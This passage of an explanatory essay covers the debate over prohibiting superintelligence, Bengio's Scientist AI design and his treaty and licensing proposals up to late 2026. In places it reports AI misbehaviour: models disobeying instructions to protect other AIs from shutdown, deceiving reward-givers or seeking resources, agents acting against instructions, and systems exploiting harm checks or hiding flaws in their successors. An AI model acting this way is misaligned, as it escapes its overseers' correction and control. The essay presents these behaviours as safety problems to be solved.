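It has also become harder to argue that superintelligence is too remote to worry about. In October 2025, Harrison Dupré could fairly report in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* that some experts thought it was a long way off. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the head of Anthropic was proposing a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI. A company is unlikely to propose a limit on something it thinks is decades away, though nobody knows whether AI building AI would lead to superintelligence.

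Harrison Dupré also objected that the statement does not mention the harm AI is already doing, from fake pornography to mental health crises among chatbot users. This is correct, though a one-sentence statement was bound to leave most things out. Kaplan goes further and says that the alarm risks drowning out more sober discussion. He offers no evidence that it has, and FLI's own work suggests otherwise. In March 2026, FLI announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to protect families from dangerous AI companion apps.

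### Would it change anything?

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), published three days after the launch, argues that the statement is futile, since AI laboratories ignored the 2023 pause letter. It also argues that no Western leader would give up superintelligence, because investors expect huge profits from it and armed forces expect an advantage. If one did, it argues, the work would move to China, to states such as North Korea, or to criminals.

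Supporters concede some of this criticism. An ignored call for action can make the next one harder, and Mowshowitz thinks the pause letter did damage because opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI.

The objection about criminals is weak for now because, as Scher and colleagues note, training a leading AI system takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide. The objection about China is more serious. ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, said in a statement against the Sanders bill that China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does". The MIRI researchers agree. They estimate that the United States would gain only about six months by pausing alone, and that a deal with China that wasn't enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years.

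The disagreement is therefore about whether China would join. Tegmark distinguishes two races. One is for economic and military power, and countries can win it with AI tools they control. The other is to build superintelligence before anyone can control it. He calls this a "suicide race" and doubts that the Chinese Communist Party would let a Chinese company join it. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, similarly argues that no government has an interest in a technology that would strip all states of their sovereignty.

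Tegmark relies mainly on a story he heard from Elon Musk about worried Chinese officials in 2023, which is thin evidence. A government might also believe that it could control a superintelligence, or fear that its rival could. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call, and anyone who believes that has a strong reason to race.

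Mindplex proposes building a good superintelligence to defend people against bad ones. This assumes that somebody knows how to build a good one, which the scientific condition requires them to establish first.

Its claim about commercial interests has held up less well than its claim about rivals. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies committed to slowing down. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses these commitments. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the Sanders bill. There is no sign that the statement caused any of this. The companies' commitments are also voluntary, and Greg Casar, the bill's co-sponsor, objected that letting companies set limits by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

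## How does Bengio think the two conditions could be met?

To meet the scientific condition, Bengio proposes Scientist AI, a design he is developing at LawZero. Developers would train it to estimate what is true instead of imitating or pleasing people. Bengio doesn't think a safe design would be enough to meet the public condition, because a safe AI could still serve a dictator. He spent much of 2026 asking governments for treaties and licensing.

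### How Scientist AI would work

Developers usually train a chatbot first to predict the next word of text that people wrote, and then reward it for answers that people rate highly. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that both stages can give a model goals that nobody chose. A model that imitates people may imitate their drive to survive, and he said some models had disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from being shut down. Rewards create a separate problem, because gaining resources or deceiving the person who gives the reward is useful for almost any goal.

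Scientist AI would use much the same text and the same kind of neural network. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, change how developers label the data and what the training aims at:

1. Software labels nearly every sentence as something somebody said, along with the source and date. A separate format for facts covers a much smaller set of material, such as checked mathematical proofs, the outputs of computer programs and direct measurements.
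2. The developer trains a model, the predictor, to explain all this material by assigning probabilities to claims. If a web page says the Earth is flat, the predictor must estimate how likely it is that the Earth really is flat, as one possible reason why somebody wrote that. Everything else in the data about the planet favours a different explanation, that the writer holds a false belief.
3. Users ask their questions in the format for facts, so the answer is the probability that a claim is true, rather than a guess at what a person would say. For harder questions, a component called the explainer proposes intermediate claims, like the lines of a proof sketch, and the predictor rates each one.
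4. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software asks the same predictor how much the answer would raise the chance of a particular harm. If the increase is above a set limit, the software withholds the answer. Bengio says that society should choose the limit.

The predictor is trained to estimate the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would give a claim after starting from some prior opinion and taking in all the data. For a claim y in a context x with a dataset D, this is P(y | x, D). The predictor only approximates this probability, and even the ideal reasoner would go wrong with poor data. So "honest" here means that the predictor gives its best estimate, which may be mistaken.

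### Why the predictor would have no goals

Bengio compares the predictor to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not people use it badly. To build a predictor that works this way, developers would follow a rule called consequence invariance, which allows them to train it only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data, and never on what happened after it gave an answer.

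Older proposals for "oracle" AIs, which would only answer questions, often lacked this rule. Bengio worries that an oracle rewarded for accurate predictions in the future could lie to obtain more computing power, or could get people killed because an empty world is easier to predict.

A dangerous predictor might still arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance of that:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

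To define R, they group untrained, randomly generated predictors by the size of their errors on the training objective. R is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply a group's share. As a hypothetical example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

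The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and the main question is whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a catastrophe would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and 100 users are severely harmed only if the predictor approves 100 bad replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors that would make all 10,000 would be 10^-20,000.

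They point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the example shows very little without it, because a neural network's mistakes often share a cause. A predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless might approve all 10,000 replies for that one reason, so R could be far larger than the example suggests.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Researchers could disprove a low estimate of R by finding many dangerous predictors with similar errors, but finding none would not prove the estimate right. The theorem also does not cover misuse by people or honest mistakes caused by too little data. The paper lists what the labelling software must do but does not give a finished algorithm for it.

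### From predictor to agent

Companies mostly want agents, AI systems that carry out tasks, but a predictor only answers questions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he had overemphasized the non-agentic side of his proposal. Software could turn the predictor into an agent by using it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, then choosing an action based on those estimates.

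The part of the system that chooses actions could learn to exploit errors in the harm check, much as people trick chatbots into breaking their rules. Bengio would train a single network to do both jobs together, so that developers could stop the action-choosing part from exploiting areas where the harm check is unreliable. The system would also estimate its own uncertainty and reject actions it could not judge well.

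Bengio said in April that the same kind of mathematics would protect these agents, but the July paper covers only the predictor and leaves agents to future work. The superintelligence that companies want to build would almost certainly be an agent, so a proof about predictors would not satisfy the scientific condition. Bengio said the agent version "might take more years than months".

### More optimism and more money

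Bengio told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier but that his optimism had since risen "by a big margin". In April he attributed the change to about eight months of mathematical work. In his October letter to AI company staff, he wrote that he had "never been more confident" of a path to AI that stays under human control.

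Yet in September he had said that humanity was "losing control" of the technology, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). The two views are compatible because he is confident that people can build safe AI but alarmed that the leading companies are not building it.

LawZero's funding has grown too. It had raised about $35 million from donors by April, and The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reported that the Canadian government had promised support. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources. Canada and Germany then provided C$300 million (a little over US$200 million), according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). A photograph in Van Dyk (2026), *Un des pionniers de l’IA dit qu’il est temps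 de «se réveiller»*, shows Bengio at a Montreal press conference on 16 September with the two countries' ministers, Evan Solomon and Karsten Wildberger. The Logic reported that by December LawZero had picked the head of a McGill University policy centre to lead its expansion to Berlin.

This is still much less than the billions that a competitive model would cost, and the mathematical guarantee requires developers to train a model from scratch. LawZero therefore plans two cheaper demonstrations. In the first, it would train small models from scratch, each with fewer than about 10 billion adjustable numbers, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. In the second, it would give up the guarantee and continue training a large existing model with the new method, to see whether deception falls without a loss of ability.

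LawZero has already had difficulty telling from test scores whether Scientist AI training makes a model less capable. Bengio said that the scores of most open models fall after almost any further training, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. The July paper still lists experimental validation as future work.

### Too late, or wrong?

Wiblin's summary of the April interview reports two objections to Scientist AI. Critics argue that it would be less technically sound in practice than in theory, and that it may arrive too late to matter because frontier AI advances so quickly and is so expensive to match. To address the second objection, Bengio proposes releasing a rough version early. Companies could use a basic predictor to check their existing agents' actions, which would reduce the risk somewhat and allow more time to develop better versions.

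Wiblin also raised the case for improving existing methods instead. If such work cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, it would reduce the risk four times as much as going from 10% to zero. Bengio replied that researchers should do both, and that his approach would cost a fraction of what the companies spend.

His reply is fair, but Wiblin's calculation also depends on companies building superintelligence at the present pace. Under a prohibition, researchers would have time to go from 10% to nearly zero before anyone built it. The prohibition would remove much of the objection that Scientist AI will come too late, and a working Scientist AI would help to end the prohibition. Bengio did not make this argument in the interview, where he mentioned neither the statement nor a ban. But he said that a demonstrably safe design would make regulation easier, and he wrote in October that groups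 like LawZero lack time and people.

### One researcher's confidence

Bengio's confidence is some evidence that the scientific condition can be met, but his view is far from a broad consensus. He acknowledged to Goldman that it is uncommon even among researchers who focus on catastrophic risk. Ten of the July paper's 16 authors are affiliated with LawZero. Agreement from outsiders who had tried to break the design, for example by using the paper's suggested search for dangerous predictors, would be stronger evidence.

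Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that is probably the field's closest thing to a consensus document. When the 2026 edition came out, he told Transformer that the pace of AI advances was "still much greater" than progress in managing the risks, which would mean the scientific condition was getting harder to meet.

Scientists would also have to agree on how safe is safe enough. In April Bengio suggested that approaching superintelligence would require safety on the scale of 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000, but he was talking only about deceptive behaviour by the AI. Asked about the overall chance of catastrophe, he said he would not be happy unless it was as low as 10^-20, a figure no experiment could confirm.

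Even if scientists agreed on a design, companies would still need to adopt it. Bengio thinks most would if it were both safe and capable, but he would want regulation for those that neglected safety.

### Who controls a safe AI?

Technical safety makes Bengio more worried about people using AI to gain power. An AI that reliably does what its owners want would be an excellent tool for watching a population, shaping its opinions and crushing opponents. He told 80,000 Hours that a worldwide AI dictatorship is now "probably even more likely" than loss of control, because he sees a technical way to prevent loss of control. He wants LawZero's board to help stop people from turning LawZero's work into "a tool of domination".

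His remedy is a treaty between countries that develop advanced AI, with three commitments:

- They would develop it safely, using Scientist AI or another method with strong assurances.
- They would not use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily.
- They would share the benefits.

Bengio would start with a coalition of perhaps ten governments, mostly democracies, and extend it to the whole world. Its members would jointly fund the most advanced AI and check one another's compliance, so that no single government could take control. He thinks such a coalition could overtake today's leading companies by backing a different method. Wiblin objected that the members might oppress everyone else or their leaders might seize power at home, whereas companies have no armies. Bengio said clear commitments would help but offered no guarantee.

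The plan looks a lot like the government consortium that Dean Ball called the worst possible way to build superintelligence. The requirement to share benefits and the ban on domination address part of Ball's concern, if other countries can enforce them. Bengio therefore wants more research on verification, including on changes to AI chips and software that would let the United States and China check on each other.

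It is less clear that the treaty would produce strong public buy-in. Governments would act for their citizens, but a government can sign a treaty that most of its citizens dislike. Sharing the benefits would probably help, since people have more reason to accept a technology that makes them better off. Bengio's public work mainly aims to make people take the risks seriously, which he finds takes hours of conversation with each person. If he succeeded, the public would be less willing to accept superintelligence in the short run. That is reasonable if he thinks people should consent after scientists have solved the safety problem.

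### What he asked governments to do

In November 2025, Bengio was promoting compulsory liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect AI developers and charge careless ones more. This could work well for harms like a large cyberattack, but it would do little about the worst cases, such as human extinction, because no insurer could pay for them.

By April 2026, Bengio's most urgent request to companies was to stop designing the next generation of AI with systems they can't trust. He called the practice the "most crazy, dangerous bet", since a deceptive system could hide flaws in its successors. A rule against it would block one likely route to superintelligence without requiring a definition of it.

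Bengio gave a fuller list on 23 September in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had acted against instructions. He said developers must show independent experts that a system is safe to train and then that it is safe to deploy. He said they should also need a licence, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and should have to carry liability insurance and report all security incidents. He also asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system.

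The text of the speech does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "prohibition". *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), which appeared the same day, has both ideas in its title.

In his speech, Bengio asked countries to agree that nobody should develop an AI system that "could cause large-scale harm". This is broader than the statement, because it would cover AI much weaker than superintelligence, such as a system that could help terrorists make a biological weapon. But a developer could satisfy it more easily, by convincing independent experts instead of the whole field. The public's role is also vaguer in the speech than in the statement. Bengio said that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all" and that companies must prove to the public that their products won't be dangerous.

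The proposal is therefore closer to the licensing regime that Tegmark defended against Ball than to the statement's text. For now, it might have much the same effect on superintelligence as the statement's prohibition. Bengio told the Council that the companies have "no convincing technical solutions" to the risks, and if he is right, none of them could get a licence to train a superintelligence.

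Scientist AI is relevant to the hardest part, the requirement to show safety before training. The July theorem is about a training method, so experts could in principle assess the argument before anyone trained a large model. They could not yet approve a model on that basis, because nobody can calculate C or R.

Bengio wrote in October that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had given the Security Council speeches "very similar to mine", but he thought their conduct did not match their words. He also recalled that the United States offered in 1946 to put the atomic bomb under international control, and that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. That failure is a discouraging precedent for his own treaty.

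In the same letter he wrote "We need to slow down" and said he did not expect sufficient regulation in time. He urged staff who prioritise safety to leave frontier companies and join efforts such as LawZero. The companies would then lose the people most likely to object to a dangerous project. Bengio acknowledged that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, but argued that their safety work was not slowing the race enough. The appeal was also partly recruitment for his own laboratory. He was still warning about the race on 24 November, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

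### The official response by December 2026

None of the main international and company responses that autumn amounts to the prohibition the statement calls for. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree on a global framework for AI risks within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), but the request is not binding. Six countries and ten companies, including Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call of 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, which is close to one of Bengio's demands, and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no common limits on risk and that the United States and China did not sign. Anthropic went further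 on its own by delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Anthropic can also end the delay whenever it likes, whereas under the statement, lifting the prohibition would depend on scientists and the public.
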